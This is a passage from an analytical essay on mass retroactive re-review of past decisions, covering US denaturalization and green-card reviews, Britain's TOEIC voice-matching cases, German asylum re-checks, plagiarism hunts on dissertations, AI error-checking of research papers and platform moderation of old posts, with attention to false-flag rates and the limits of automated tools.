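*Maslenjak* was a criminal case, though, and the protection in civil suits is incomplete. In *Kungys v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that a concealed fact must be material, meaning it would tend to influence the decision. But the Court also held that an applicant who lies orally under oath to gain citizenship can fail the requirement of good moral character even if the lie was immaterial.

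Applicants for citizenship are asked whether they have ever committed a crime for which they were not arrested. TRAC, a research center at Syracuse University that compiles federal court data, warns in *Denaturalization Lawsuits Jump in May and June 2026* (2026) that in some places this could include speeding, fishing without a license or walking a dog off its leash. It found nothing so trivial among the 62 suits whose grounds it could identify. But data matching could produce thousands of such cases if a government wanted them.

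### Operation Janus: from 315,000 records to 89 referrals

In 2008 a border official found 206 people who had received a final deportation order and then obtained a green card, citizenship or another benefit under a different name. The government had missed them because their old fingerprints were on paper cards, which its computers could not search. The search for more such people became known as Operation Janus.

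| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| People whose older fingerprints were missing from the digital database | About 315,000 |
| Records digitized before the money ran out | About 167,000 |
| People found to have become citizens after a removal order under another identity, without digital prints on file at the time | At least 858 |
| Citizenship cases that staff reviewed by hand | About 2,000 |
| Cases in which USCIS thought the person had concealed information and become a citizen unlawfully | About 1,600 |
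| Cases referred to the Justice Department by May 2018 | 89 |

These figures come from TRAC. The stages are not exact subsets of one another, because staff kept finding more people after the count of 858.

Comparing two digitized fingerprints costs almost nothing, but digitizing the prints was expensive. Staff had to pull each card from a paper file by hand, and some cards were missing or too blurred to use, according to DHS OIG's *Potentially Ineligible Individuals Have Been Granted U.S. Citizenship* (2016). DHS OIG is the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes USCIS. Congress had provided $5 million, or about $30 for each of the 167,000 records. A language model would have saved little of that money, because staff would still have had to find and scan the cards.

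The matches were good indicators of concealment. The inspector general's staff looked at 216 of the files and found that none of the applicants had disclosed the other identity and the deportation order on the citizenship form. Only four admitted to them when an officer asked. Staff later reviewed about 2,000 cases by hand, and USCIS thought about 80 percent of them involved unlawful concealment, though no court had yet tested that view.

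The remaining 20 percent show why human review was necessary. USCIS officials told the inspector general that neither a second identity nor an old deportation order automatically disqualifies someone. Baljinder Singh, the first person to lose citizenship through Operation Janus, was ordered deported in his absence as a teenager. According to the Migration Policy Institute, the order went to an address where he no longer lived.

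After the matching, officers had to study each file and write a sworn statement of the reasons for revoking citizenship. Government lawyers then had to decide whether they could win. By April 2020 USCIS had prepared 2,628 of these statements, for Janus and other cases, but had referred only 502 cases to the Justice Department's immigration litigators, according to The Intercept's *Little-Known Federal Software Can Trigger Revocation of Citizenship* (2021). Few of them reached a judge, and TRAC counted only 125 civil suits in federal courts from 2008 through 2025. The Migration Policy Institute gives higher averages, including about 25 suits a year during Donald Trump's first term, but even at that rate 1,600 cases would have taken 64 years.

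The work of litigation therefore limited the number of cases, which protected citizens in a way that no deadline did. AI could weaken this protection too. A model can summarize a 500-page immigration file and draft the sworn statement, which would let the same lawyers bring more cases, although a judge would still need as much time to hear each contested one.

In 2018 the government's budget request included plans to review the files of 700,000 citizens, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS reportedly launches a large scale denaturalization operation*. The government had referred 95 cases since January 2017.

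### New reviews of old approvals

On 21 November 2025 USCIS ordered a re-review of all refugees admitted under President Joe Biden, about 233,000 people (Lind 2025, *The Throughline*). Five days later someone shot two National Guard members in Washington, killing one, and the authorities accused an Afghan man. The USCIS director testified that within hours the homeland security secretary also ordered a re-review of immigration benefits already approved for people from countries the president had listed as high-risk (Edlow 2026, *Oversight of the Department of Homeland Security*).

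By January 2026 the list covered 39 countries and the Palestinian territories. The re-review applied to approvals since 20 January 2021, the day Biden took office, but the guidance allowed officers to go back further, so the look-back period had no fixed start in practice.

Refugees in Minnesota were affected first. In an operation called PARRIS, USCIS began new background checks and interviews of the state's 5,600 refugees who did not yet have green cards. Officers also reconsidered whether each refugee's original claim had been sound. A February 2026 memorandum authorized the government to arrest and detain refugees for this review if they had been in the country for a year without getting a green card. USCIS later lifted its freeze on the applications of people who had passed the review.

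Another unit re-examined green cards that had already been granted. It belongs to what USCIS calls its Tactical Operations Division, which also has teams for denaturalization and refugees, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Gujarat Samachar's *Trump govt reviews 2,900 Green Cards* (2026) summarizes internal figures on the unit's work that The New York Times obtained. About 40 officers had taken up nearly 2,900 files by 7 May 2026. Roughly 80 percent needed no further action, and more than 500 were still open. The Korea Daily's *DHS Launches Green Card Review Targeting Past Cases* puts the number at about 2,890 and says the files were approvals from the Biden years.

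At least 50 people, about 2 percent of those reviewed, faced possible deportation, according to the Times, as quoted in Raw Story's *Trump expands deportation dragnet to snare new group of legal permanent residents*. The share could rise as officers finish the open files. It reflects only officials' suspicions, since most of these people are entitled to a hearing before an immigration judge.

In Operation Janus, staff confirmed about 80 percent of the flags they checked by hand, while the green card unit dropped about 80 percent. A fingerprint match gives an officer one specific fact to check, whereas the green card unit searched criminal records and old applications for any ground for deportation. Edlow testified that his fraud team found fraud in 65 percent of the more than 21,000 investigations it completed in about a year. But the team investigates people whom somebody already suspects,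 so the rate of fraud in a whole archive is likely to be much lower.

### How much of this is AI?

In December 2025, USCIS announced a vetting center in Atlanta that would examine pending applications and review ones the agency had already approved. These reviews would use "state-of-the-art technologies, including artificial intelligence", according to USCIS's *U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services Establishes New Center to Strengthen Immigration Screening* (2025). The center later led the refugee reviews in Minnesota.

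The announcement did not name the tools. The department's inventory of AI uses lists several candidates, which Alma, a company that sells immigration services to employers, has summarized. One model compares the written stories in refugee and asylum applications and flags similar passages. Another sorts scanned evidence so officers can find documents faster. DHS says officers make the decisions and the tools only support them.

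The story-matching tool could easily be used on closed files, but its flags would need careful reading. Two applicants may use the same sentences because someone sold them both a false story, or because they had the same interpreter or fled the same attack.

An older system, ATLAS, runs immigrants' details through government databases and applies fixed rules to look for fraud and security risks. In 2019 it carried out 16.5 million screenings and produced 124,000 flags for officers to examine, or fewer than one per 100 screenings. An internal memo obtained by civil rights groups shows that it can screen people after approval as well as before. New adverse information in another government database can trigger a fresh check. USCIS said in March 2026 that it was building a similar function to send automatic notices of fingerprint matches and new criminal information.

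ATLAS treats the information in those databases as accurate. The Intercept found that a person who wants to correct an error has to contact the office that runs the database, and many people would have no way to learn that the error exists.

Nothing published so far shows that a language model has read closed immigration files in bulk, or that AI chose the 2,890 green card cases. USCIS has not given error rates for the tools its vetting center uses. In a letter to the Government Accountability Office, ten Democratic senators asked which AI tools USCIS had used to select refugees for new interviews, and whether it had told those tools to consider national origin (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2026). The best-documented successes, those of Operation Janus, came from fingerprint matching and human review.

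### The surge in denaturalization suits

In June 2025, the Justice Department told its lawyers to prioritize denaturalization. It listed ten categories of cases, the last covering any other case it considered important enough. Few suits followed at first, and TRAC found only eight in all of 2025.

The administration then stepped up its effort, telling USCIS to refer 100 to 200 denaturalization cases a month, according to the Migration Policy Institute. By April 2026 the Justice Department had identified 384 citizens and spread their cases over 39 regional prosecutors' offices, according to FOX 13 News' *Justice Department targets hundreds in denaturalization push*. This eased the bottleneck that had held up Operation Janus, but by moving lawyers from other work, not by using better software.

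Denaturalization suits rose from at least 15 in May to 50 in July. *Mass denaturalization push falls sharply despite historic surge* (Rahman, 2026) gives TRAC's later counts as 28 in August, 39 in September, 26 in October and 12 in November. The total for January to November was 210, far more than in the previous 18 years combined. The government had reportedly planned 250 suits by October, but these figures imply that it had filed about 172 by the end of September.

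The campaign may be continuing despite the drop. Jonathan Micale, a researcher at TRAC, thinks the Justice Department may be negotiating agreements in which people give up their citizenship without a contested case. Such an agreement becomes visible only when a court enters it as a judgment. If he is right, more citizens may be losing their status without a judge testing the evidence, which would remove much of the protection of the high standard of proof.

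Many of the suits concern serious crimes. The Justice Department (2026) announced 40 of them in October, against people it accused of offenses such as voluntary manslaughter and acting as a foreign agent. One defendant, a Florida woman, became a citizen in 2018 and was convicted of a money-laundering conspiracy two years later. She admitted in the criminal case that she had joined the scheme before she naturalized. A program could find cases like hers by comparing the dates of crimes with the dates of citizenship oaths.

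TRAC could identify the grounds of 62 suits, including 28 from May and June 2026, and thought that all 62 looked justified. False identity was the most common ground. Three of the June suits relied on a USCIS fingerprint specialist, which suggests that the agency has gone back to the Janus records. TRAC could not identify the grounds of the other 104 suits because many courts keep the complaints off their public websites.

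### Why the government wants to look back, and what its critics say

The government has a good fairness argument. An applicant who disclosed an old deportation order risked refusal, while one who hid it under another name became a citizen. Naturalized citizens can work in law enforcement, hold security clearances and sponsor relatives, so the inspector general treated the missing fingerprints as more than a clerical problem.

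USCIS (2026) makes the broader claim that earlier vetting was "wholly inadequate" and that people had become citizens who should not have. The senators objected that it had offered no evidence, and they suspect that the re-reviews are a pretext for targeting immigrants. DHS has since pointed to an inspector general's report that found a 40 percent error rate in asylum decisions for Afghans, according to Newsroom America. That is a reason to look more closely at those decisions, but it doesn't by itself mean that 40 percent of the people should have been refused, because an officer can skip a required step and still reach the right result.

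Another critic, former USCIS official Sarah Pierce, argued that the green card review may draw staff away from a backlog of more than 11 million applications. If the 2 percent figure holds, officers study about 50 files for every person they think the government could deport.

The referral quota is harder to defend than the search. Nobody knows how many citizens lied about something important, so a target of 100 to 200 a month cannot reflect that number. Once officers run out of strong cases, they will be under pressure to refer weak ones. The senators also cite a journalist's report that Stephen Miller, a senior White House adviser, picked lawyers to check the Minnesota interviews because "too many people were being reaffirmed as refugees". If that is true, the review was not really open to finding that the first decision was right.

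The Migration Policy Institute adds that the campaign may work mainly through fear, since far more people will worry about losing their citizenship than will ever lose it. Some fear that the government will use the vague tenth category against people for their opinions. Repose is partly meant to prevent that kind of abuse of power. The suits TRAC could examine don't show this happening so far, but most complaints are hidden, so it would be hard to notice.

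### Britain: 97 percent of tests under suspicion

Britain used machines to re-examine old evidence on a much larger scale, and it took away people's status before letting them contest the decision. Foreign students had to prove their English to extend a visa, and many took the TOEIC test, run by the American organization Educational Testing Service (ETS). In February 2014 the BBC broadcast secret recordings of organized cheating, including stand-ins taking the speaking test for candidates at one test center.

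The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, asked ETS to check its past tests. ETS had kept the recordings and ran them through voice-recognition software, which looked for the same voice on tests taken under different names. Two trained listeners then checked each match. The software was not a language model, but this was still a mass re-review.

The National Audit Office reported the results in 2019. Of about 58,500 tests taken in Britain between 2011 and 2014, ETS called 58 percent "invalid", meaning that it had found direct evidence of a stand-in. It called another 39 percent "questionable", usually because the candidate had used a test center with many invalid results. Only about 3 percent escaped suspicion. People with questionable results could generally take a new test. But the Home Office treated an invalid result as proof of fraud, and cancelled or refused visas without first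 getting an expert opinion on the voice evidence. More than 11,000 people who had taken the test left the country, including about 2,500 whom the government removed by force.

Experts disagreed about how far to trust the matches. Philip Harrison, a forensic speech scientist who gave evidence for some of the students, criticized the lack of information about how ETS had tested its method. Peter French, whom the Home Office later hired, estimated that well under 1 percent of the results were false positives. He based this on a 2 percent error rate in a trial with recordings from a different ETS test, and assumed that the human listeners had caught most such errors. If 1 percent of the invalid results were wrong, that would be about 340 tests.

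The software also could not show whether the recording filed under a student's name came from his own test. If he heard a stranger on it, he might have sent a stand-in, or the test center might have mixed up or swapped the files, and the voice match would look the same in both cases. Students often had trouble getting the recording at all, and an innocent student could offer little besides his own account of the day and the quality of his English.

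In 2016 a tribunal found "multiple frailties" in the Home Office's evidence and thought it just sufficient to require an answer from the student. But in *DK and RK* (2022), after hearing much more about the method, the same tribunal called the evidence "amply sufficient" for that purpose and considered a mix-up of recordings unlikely. Judges still have to weigh what each student says against the Home Office's evidence.

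At first, many students could appeal only after leaving the country. The Court of Appeal held in *Ahsan* (2017) that this was not an adequate remedy, because a person accused of lying needs to give evidence to the judge directly. By 2019, tribunals had heard about 12,500 appeals connected with the test, and people had won about 3,600 of them, or 29 percent. This figure doesn't measure how many people were wrongly flagged, because an appeal can succeed for another reason, such as the person's family life in Britain, and many who left never appealed.

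The Home Office handled the flags badly, even though the great majority may well have been right. Students who were wrongly flagged had paid for a course and could lose the degree, the fees and the right to return. The Home Office could have obtained the expert opinion and the recordings before it cancelled anything, as an American prosecutor would have to do before going to court.

### Germany: checking everyone

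For years, German law required the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees to re-examine every grant of asylum or refugee status, normally within three years. Human officers checked whether the person still needed protection and whether the grant had been wrong from the start, for example because of a false identity.

Germany had good reasons to review the grants of 2015 and 2016. So many people had arrived that the office approved many Syrians and others based on a written questionnaire, without an interview. In 2017 the police arrested a German army officer, Franco A., who had obtained protection by posing as a Syrian refugee. Parliament then extended the deadlines for these reviews and, from December 2018, required refugees to cooperate with them.

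The office completed about 85,000 reviews in 2018 and left the person's status unchanged in about 99 percent of them. In 2019 it completed about 170,000 and left the status unchanged in about 97 percent. Some of the few people who lost their status did so because the office now considered the places they came from safe, not because they had deceived anyone.

A 2018 plan gives an idea of the staff time. After allegations of corruption at its Bremen branch, the office intended to have about 70 people recheck some 18,000 positive decisions in three months, which allowed a little under two hours for each. At two hours each, the 170,000 reviews of 2019 would have taken 340,000 hours, or about 190 working years. That is roughly 60 hours for every status the office took away, and the actual figure was probably higher because many reviews included an interview.

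A review can be useful even if it confirms almost every decision. The German public had reason to doubt decisions made on paper, and the checks showed that almost all of them could stand. But a random sample of a few thousand files would have shown that too, at a small fraction of the cost and without making hundreds of thousands of refugees wait for a letter.

Language models could cut the reading time in a program like this one, but not the time spent on interviews. Germany chose instead to do less checking, and since January 2023 the office has reviewed a grant only if it has a specific reason to. The government said it made the change partly to free staff for new asylum applications.

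## Degrees and published research: judging old work by new checks

Dissertations and research papers are public, so anyone can recheck thousands of them and post the results online, whereas tax returns and asylum files are confidential and usually only the authority that holds them can check them again. Outsiders need no ground for reopening and face no deadline, and the publicity can ruin someone's reputation before a university or journal has decided anything. Many universities can also revoke a degree decades later, and a journal can correct or retract a paper of any age.

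### What text matching finds

Plagiarism software typically splits a text into short, overlapping strings of, say, five words and searches a database of other texts for the same strings. It joins neighboring matches into passages and calculates what share of the text they cover.

The percentage of a text that matches other sources is a poor guide to plagiarism. In a 60,000-word dissertation, a 12 percent match covers 7,200 words, and all of them could be marked quotations, references and stock phrases such as "the difference was not statistically significant". A 3 percent match could be 1,800 words taken from one article without credit. A match also doesn't establish who copied from whom, since the other text may be the later one, or both may quote a third text.

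The software also misses undigitized sources and most translated passages. Language models can recognize translated or reworded text, so they could uncover a lot of old copying. But whether a reworded paragraph needed a footnote is often a matter of opinion and may depend on what the field expected at the time.

### Dissernet and the Russian time limit

In 2013, a group of Russian scientists and journalists founded Dissernet, a volunteer network that looks for plagiarism in dissertations. A program written by the physicist Andrei Rostovtsev compared digitized dissertations with one another. Volunteers then checked the matches and published page-by-page tables of the copied text. They found that one politician's dissertation on the meat industry had been copied from an earlier one on confectionery, with chocolate changed to beef.

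By 2016 Dissernet had named more than 5,600 suspected plagiarists, including about one in nine members of the lower house of parliament. Its complaints led to hundreds of revoked degrees, a small fraction of the cases it had documented.

One reason was the time limit. Until 2013 a complaint had to come within three years of the award. The government then extended the period to ten years, but only for degrees awarded from 2011 onward. Someone who received a degree in December 2010 could keep it for good, even if every page was copied, while someone who received one a month later could still lose it in 2020. The cut-off preserved the protection that holders of older degrees had already gained under the three-year rule. It also protected many officials who had bought or copied dissertations in the 2000s. Dissernet could still publish its tables, so readers could learn about the copying even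 when the degree was safe.

In 2016, a group that included someone from Dissernet filed a different kind of complaint against the culture minister, Vladimir Medinsky, arguing mainly that his 2011 history dissertation was unscientific. The national degree commission let him keep the degree in 2017, against the advice of its own expert council. Whatever the dissertation's quality, the complainants were asking for a second opinion on work that examiners had accepted, which is a weaker reason for revoking a degree than a copied page.

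In 2019 the company Antiplagiat used text matching to search about four million Russian-language papers and found more than 70,000 that had been published at least twice. A commission of the Russian Academy of Sciences asked journals to retract 2,528 papers, and by January 2020 the journals had agreed to retract 869.

### VroniPlag and whether plagiarism should expire

VroniPlag is a German wiki, founded in 2011, where volunteers show passages from dissertations beside their probable sources. A similar site had just reported copied text on 94 percent of the pages in the dissertation of Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, the defense minister, who lost his doctorate and resigned.

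The debate on time limits sharpened in 2013, when the University of Düsseldorf revoked the doctorate it had awarded in 1980 to Annette Schavan, the education minister. An anonymous critic had documented the disputed passages on a separate website. Her defenders said the university was applying modern citation standards to education research of the 1970s. The university, and later an administrative court, held that authors already had to mark other people's words and ideas at that time. Schavan resigned as minister, and because the doctorate was her only degree, she was left at 57 without any university qualification.

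German law generally sets no absolute deadline for withdrawing something a person obtained by deception. After Schavan's case, some legal scholars and university leaders proposed one, often of ten years, but Germany has not adopted a general limit. After three decades the supervisor may be dead and the notes gone, and the person's career mostly rests on later work. Opponents of a deadline replied that a dissertation stays in the library, where people go on citing it, and that the writer whose text was copied still gets no credit. Those are good reasons to mark the copied pages but weaker reasons to take away the degree.

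A deadline would not have helped another minister, Franziska Giffey, because her doctorate was only nine years old when VroniPlag questioned it in 2019. The Free University of Berlin reprimanded her that year but let her keep it. After a legal opinion cast doubt on the reprimand, the university withdrew its decision, began a new review and revoked the doctorate in 2021. A rule making the result of the first review final would have let her keep the degree.

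### A university's power to revoke: *Hartzell v. S.O.*

In 2008, the University of Texas at Austin awarded a chemistry doctorate to a woman whom the courts call S.O. It later concluded that she had misreported data in her dissertation. She disputed this and sued, arguing that Texas law let the university award degrees but not take them back.

In *Hartzell v. S.O.* (2023), the Texas Supreme Court ruled for the university, holding that the power to award degrees includes the power to revoke one that the student, because of academic misconduct, did not earn. The ruling does not let a university punish graduates for later conduct. Dissenting judges objected that the legislature had never granted this power and that it did not follow from the power to award degrees.

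The majority treated revoking a degree as correcting a university's certification that had turned out to be untrue, but revocation is also a severe penalty for the graduate. The ruling set no deadline, so a Texas university that ran a language model over all its old dissertations could act on what it found from any decade, provided it gave each graduate a fair hearing.

### AI detectors and old coursework

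A university might also want to know which old essays a chatbot wrote. AI-text detectors estimate this from patterns in the wording. Unlike text matching, they produce only a score, not a source that a person can compare with the essay.

Early AI detectors were unreliable. OpenAI withdrew its own in 2023, after reporting that it caught 26 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human writing. The same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 percent of English essays by non-native speakers. The best commercial detectors have since improved greatly. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found in 2025 that one of them made almost no errors on passages of reasonable length, though an open-source detector still flagged a large share of human text. Turnitin, whose detector many universities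 use, has said that it wrongly flags less than 1 percent of documents. Vanderbilt University switched the tool off after calculating that, even at a 1 percent error rate, it would wrongly flag about 750 of the 75,000 papers the university submitted in a year.

Universities can measure an AI detector's false-flag rate on their own archives. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so almost every flag on an older essay is false. If a department runs a detector on 10,000 essays from 2015 to 2019 and gets 80 flags, the false-flag rate is about 0.8 percent. The rate for later essays could be higher, because the detector's makers may have trained it on old student writing and later students used grammar tools that rewrite sentences.

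A detector score alone is far too little evidence to reopen a degree. Someone who wrote an essay in 2023 may no longer have the drafts that could clear them. Many courses also had no rule on chatbots at the time, so even a correctly flagged essay might not involve misconduct.

### 50,000 psychology papers on PubPeer

In August 2016, Chris Hartgerink of Tilburg University posted automatic reports on about 50,000 psychology papers to PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. The reports came from statcheck, a program that uses fixed rules to find statistical results in a paper and recalculate their *p-values*. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. Psychologists usually call a result significant if p is below .05.

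Suppose a paper compares two groups and reports t(28) = 1.90, p = .03. The 28 reflects the sample size, and the 1.90 measures the difference between the groups. From these, statcheck calculates p = .07, which is not significant, so the paper looks wrong. But if the authors tested only for an effect in the direction they had predicted, p is half as large, .034, and the paper is correct. The program searches for words such as "one-tailed" to identify these tests, but authors don't always use them. It can also misjudge p-values that authors have adjusted for multiple tests.

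In an earlier study of eight psychology journals, Michèle Nuijten and colleagues had run statcheck on results going back to 1985. About half of the papers it could check contained at least one inconsistent p-value, and about one in eight had an inconsistency that might have changed a conclusion. Most of the inconsistencies were small, and many were probably typing or rounding mistakes.

Authors objected mainly to how they learned of the PubPeer reports. The German Psychological Society complained that nobody had consulted the authors before publication and that it was hard to get wrong reports removed. Hartgerink had also posted reports on papers with no inconsistencies, so some authors received an alarming email about a paper that was fine. Defenders answered that the reports contained a warning about possible errors and that anyone could repeat the calculation in a minute.

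Some psychology journals then began to run statcheck on manuscripts before publication, which let authors fix their mistakes in private. Nuijten and Jelte Wicherts later found that inconsistencies fell much more steeply in those journals than in comparable ones.

### Language models as error checkers

In 2024 a widely reported study warned about flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils. It used a safe dose of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight but miscalculated the limit for a 60-kilogram person as 42,000 nanograms a day instead of 420,000. The estimated exposure of 34,700 nanograms a day was about 8 percent of the correct limit, not 83 percent. The journal published a correction. Researchers then showed that an AI model could have found the mistake in seconds, according to Nature's *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (2025), and volunteers founded The Black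 Spatula Project to find out how many such errors language models can detect. According to heise online's *No more calculation errors?*, checking a paper cost them between 15 cents and several dollars.

Larger efforts followed. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, in papers from leading AI conferences and a journal. The research group MathArena used GPT-6.1 Sol to search for counterexamples to theorems in mathematics preprints, in a study summarized in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). The mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026) described a small trial of his own in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* In November 2026, Casey Handmer, who is not a professional astrophysicist, posted a list of 872 "major errors" that Claude Opus 5.5 had reported in astrophysics papers.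 Durrett (2026) examined the list with a specialist for *In defense of astrophysics*.

| Review | Papers checked closely | How many reported errors held up |
|---|---|---|
| The Black Spatula Project | About 500 by early 2025 | About 90 percent, by the project's estimate |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 2,500 | 263 of the 316 that people checked |
| MathArena | 656 | No separate human figure in the summary |
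| Castillo-Ramirez | A few dozen | 5 of 5 |
| Handmer | 659 | Unknown; a specialist rejected some of the few he examined |

The 83 percent that Bianchi and colleagues found is encouraging but probably too high. They did the checking themselves, and they drew their sample from papers in which the AI had reported a serious mistake. The AI reported at least one mistake in 99 percent of all the papers, and most of the mistakes were minor. When Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, the AI found 60 percent of them.

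In the MathArena study, GPT-6.1 Sol found a counterexample in almost two-thirds of the 656 papers, but mostly to careless wording or to claims with a simple repair. It reported major errors in 39 papers, or about 6 percent. It reported major errors in only two of 137 papers from August and September 2026. Tim Gehrunger, one of the researchers, thinks many authors now run an AI check before they post, though errors in partly AI-written proofs may also be harder for a model to spot. He advises mathematicians to check their older papers too.

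A counterexample is an unusually good flag because a mathematician can often verify it in minutes. Many claims on Handmer's list are harder to settle. He had indexed about 150,000 papers and screened 50,000, but mostly for plagiarism, retractions and chatbot phrases, and he found very little. The 872 errors came from the 659 papers that got a closer look. At Durrett's request, the astrophysicist Paul Torrey looked at a few of the errors that he knew about. The first on the list concerned a claim that simulations of galaxies matched observations. Torrey thought the claim was perhaps generous but had evidence behind it, and that the AI's "correct" version relied too much on one calibration that astronomers generally avoid. He had little reason to defend the claim, since he had co-written a paper that the audit listed as criticizing it. Durrett thought the audit ended up "spending human time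 fixing AI's errors".

Outsiders can also choose their targets. Shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the economist Tyler Cowen promoted an anonymous AI audit of papers by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman. Kelkar (2026) reports in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* that two AI agents tried to replicate the analysis and a third checked the results, but the auditor published neither data nor code. Zucman called the audit a hit job. Kelkar is a colleague of the two economists at Berkeley, but the complaint about missing data and code is fair, because nobody could check the audit's accusations of faulty analysis.

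*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that the best detection rate among AI models on economics papers with a single known error rose from about 30 percent to 99 percent in eighteen months. The rate was lower when a paper contained several errors, and the models' confidence scores were still too unreliable for a person to use in deciding which flags to skip.

There is still no good count of the corrections that followed from these checks. Handmer wrote that most of the errors on his list remained uncorrected, though those the AI got wrong need no correction. Castillo-Ramirez says that journals rarely publish corrections and that specialists often know about mistakes nobody has written down. One of his five flags concerned a theorem in his own 2023 paper. His co-author had noticed the mistake months earlier, and the theorem still seems to hold. *How Ten Publishers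 Retract Research* (2026) argues that the number of papers a publisher retracts depends partly on its willingness and capacity to act. A shortage of editors could therefore limit corrections much as a shortage of lawyers limited denaturalization suits.

### When a computer checks every step

*Proof assistants* such as Lean and Isabelle are programs that accept a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. A language model can look for errors by reading the paper, but a proof assistant can check a proof only after someone, today often an AI, has translated it into the program's language. The program rejects any step that the translator can't justify.

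When the mathematician Sébastien Gouëzel tried to formalize a 2013 theorem by Vladimir Shchur about curves in certain curved spaces, he found a gap in the published proof. The theorem was still true, and the two men repaired the proof together, verified the result with the proof assistant Isabelle, and published the corrected proof in the same journal in 2019.

In 2024, a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem found a false argument in work from the 1960s that part of modern number theory relied on. The main results still held because other authors had proved them differently. So a failed step in the proof checker Lean is initially only a reason to investigate, since the theorem may be true or the translation into Lean may be faulty.

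A completed formal proof is stronger evidence that a result is correct than an AI review that finds no mistakes. Castillo-Ramirez points out that an AI's failure to find a mistake does not mean the paper is correct. But formalizing everything in a paper can take weeks, and he thinks a quick search for concrete mistakes is enough for most papers. A formal proof also covers only the statement that was formalized, so a person still has to check that this statement matches the published one.

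### Max Planck's retracted essays

In 2026 the historian Yves Gingras noticed Max Planck's name on a list of Nobel laureates with retracted papers. The publisher Springer Nature had withdrawn two philosophical essays that Planck published in a German journal in 1940 and 1942. The undated notices gave only "copyright violation" as the reason. The publisher had also removed the texts, although a retracted paper normally stays online with a notice (Lee, 2026, *A Physics Giant Had His Papers Retracted Decades After His Death*).

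Planck had published the essays in several places. *The Curious Case of Max Planck retracted papers* (Gingras and Khelfaoui, 2026) argues that this was a normal way to reach more readers at the time. The practice became a problem only later, when universities began counting papers and publishers began treating each one as property. The paper concludes that applying terms such as "duplicate publication" and "self-plagiarism" to that period distorts the record.

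Some press coverage blamed a bot, which Springer Nature denied. Its head of research integrity, Tim Kersjes, said the retraction was "a human error", that it dated from 2011, and that no software would have been involved. He added that records were limited and most of the people responsible had left. On 6 July 2026 the publisher restored both essays, with notices that give the dates and admit the mistake.

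Gingras still doubts that anyone found two short essays by browsing through decades of journals. He told Retraction Watch (2026), a website that tracks retractions, that an automated copyright or duplicate check probably flagged them before a person decided. He has no direct evidence of this, and the publisher has few records that could disprove it, so the case can't be used as an example of AI error. It does show that a present-day rule can make an old, accepted practice look like an offense. The mistaken retractions stood for more than fourteen years, although they had been in Retraction Watch's public database for about a decade.

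A language model that applied only current publishing rules could easily repeat this error across whole archives. It would correctly flag reused text in old papers but misinterpret it.

### Correcting the record and punishing the person

A scientific record should stay open to correction because people keep using it. A wrong dose in a paper from 1985 can still harm a patient in 2026, and researchers can build on a false theorem for decades. Victoria University of Wellington's *AI will soon be able to audit all published research* (2025) calls self-correction "fundamental to science". On this view, a deadline for corrections would make no sense.

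The case for finality is stronger for a degree, because people rely on it much as they rely on a benefit award. An engineer who earned one in 1996 has built her career on it, and her employers now know her work far better than they know her dissertation.

Both views can hold because a university can correct the record without revoking the degree. Suppose a search in 2026 finds that the engineer copied six pages of her literature review. Her university can attach a notice to the dissertation that identifies the pages and credits their real author. Readers then have all the information they need, so revoking her degree would add nothing for them, though it might deter future students a little.

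This works less well if she copied the whole dissertation. The degree then certifies research she never did, and an honest candidate may have lost a job to her. Many people would reject any deadline in that case. But if the worry is whether she can design a safe bridge, her employer or licensing board can test her current skills, much as a benefit agency checks whether someone is entitled now without reopening an old award.

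Judging a paper is never completely separate from judging its author, because a correction names the author. *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016) found that authors' scholarly impact fell significantly after a retraction. More than half of the retractions it classified were for misconduct, so the average may overstate the effect of retracting a paper for an honest mistake. In a 2013 study, Susan Feng Lu and colleagues found that authors who reported their own errors suffered no such loss of citations to their earlier work.

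Journals can therefore make corrections less punishing by letting authors report errors first and by stating plainly whether anyone did anything wrong. Castillo-Ramirez suggests a public record for each paper, showing which mistakes people have reported, whether anyone has confirmed them, and whether the authors have fixed them. But unconfirmed AI flags listed there under an author's name could do the same harm as the statcheck reports. The author should at least get a chance to respond before a flag becomes public.

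## Online content: old posts, old removals and old penalties

A social media platform stores billions of old posts, writes the rules for them, and can delete any of them in seconds. According to the European Commission, 99 percent of platforms' moderation decisions in the EU in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms, rather than removing content reported as illegal. A platform can therefore tighten a rule and apply it to posts from any year, whereas a tax authority would need a new law.

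Suppose a student named Ana posted videos of street protests in 2017. In 2026 the platform might restore a video that it wrongly removed in 2020, lift a ban it imposed on her account in 2021, or remove a video that it had left up for nine years. Restoring a wrongly removed video takes little effort and rarely harms anyone. To lift the ban, the platform would have to judge her whole record, including posts it may no longer store. Removing the nine-year-old video would upset her expectation that it was safe, but it might not reverse any earlier decision, because quite possibly nobody at the platform had ever looked at it.

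### How a platform searches its archive

A search of old posts usually starts with a new rule or a new tool. In June 2019 YouTube banned videos that justify discrimination by claiming one group is superior, and applied the rule to videos it had previously allowed. From April to June it removed more than 100,000 videos for hate speech, about five times as many as in the previous quarter. It also deleted, and later restored, the channel of Scott Allsop, a history teacher who had posted archive footage of the Nazis.

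In 2017 YouTube removed thousands of videos that documented the war in Syria. It had begun looking for extremist videos with a machine-learning *classifier*, a program that estimates how likely a post is to break a rule. It restored many of the removed videos after journalists and human rights groups complained.

A language model can apply a new rule to old text as soon as someone writes the rule down. If a post and the rule together take 500 tokens, Haiku 5.5 could check a billion posts for about $29,000 at the batch price used earlier. If it wrongly flagged one acceptable post in 1,000, it would produce about a million false flags. Checking those at one minute each would take one person about nine working years, so a platform may be tempted to delete the flagged posts immediately, notify their owners and wait for appeals.

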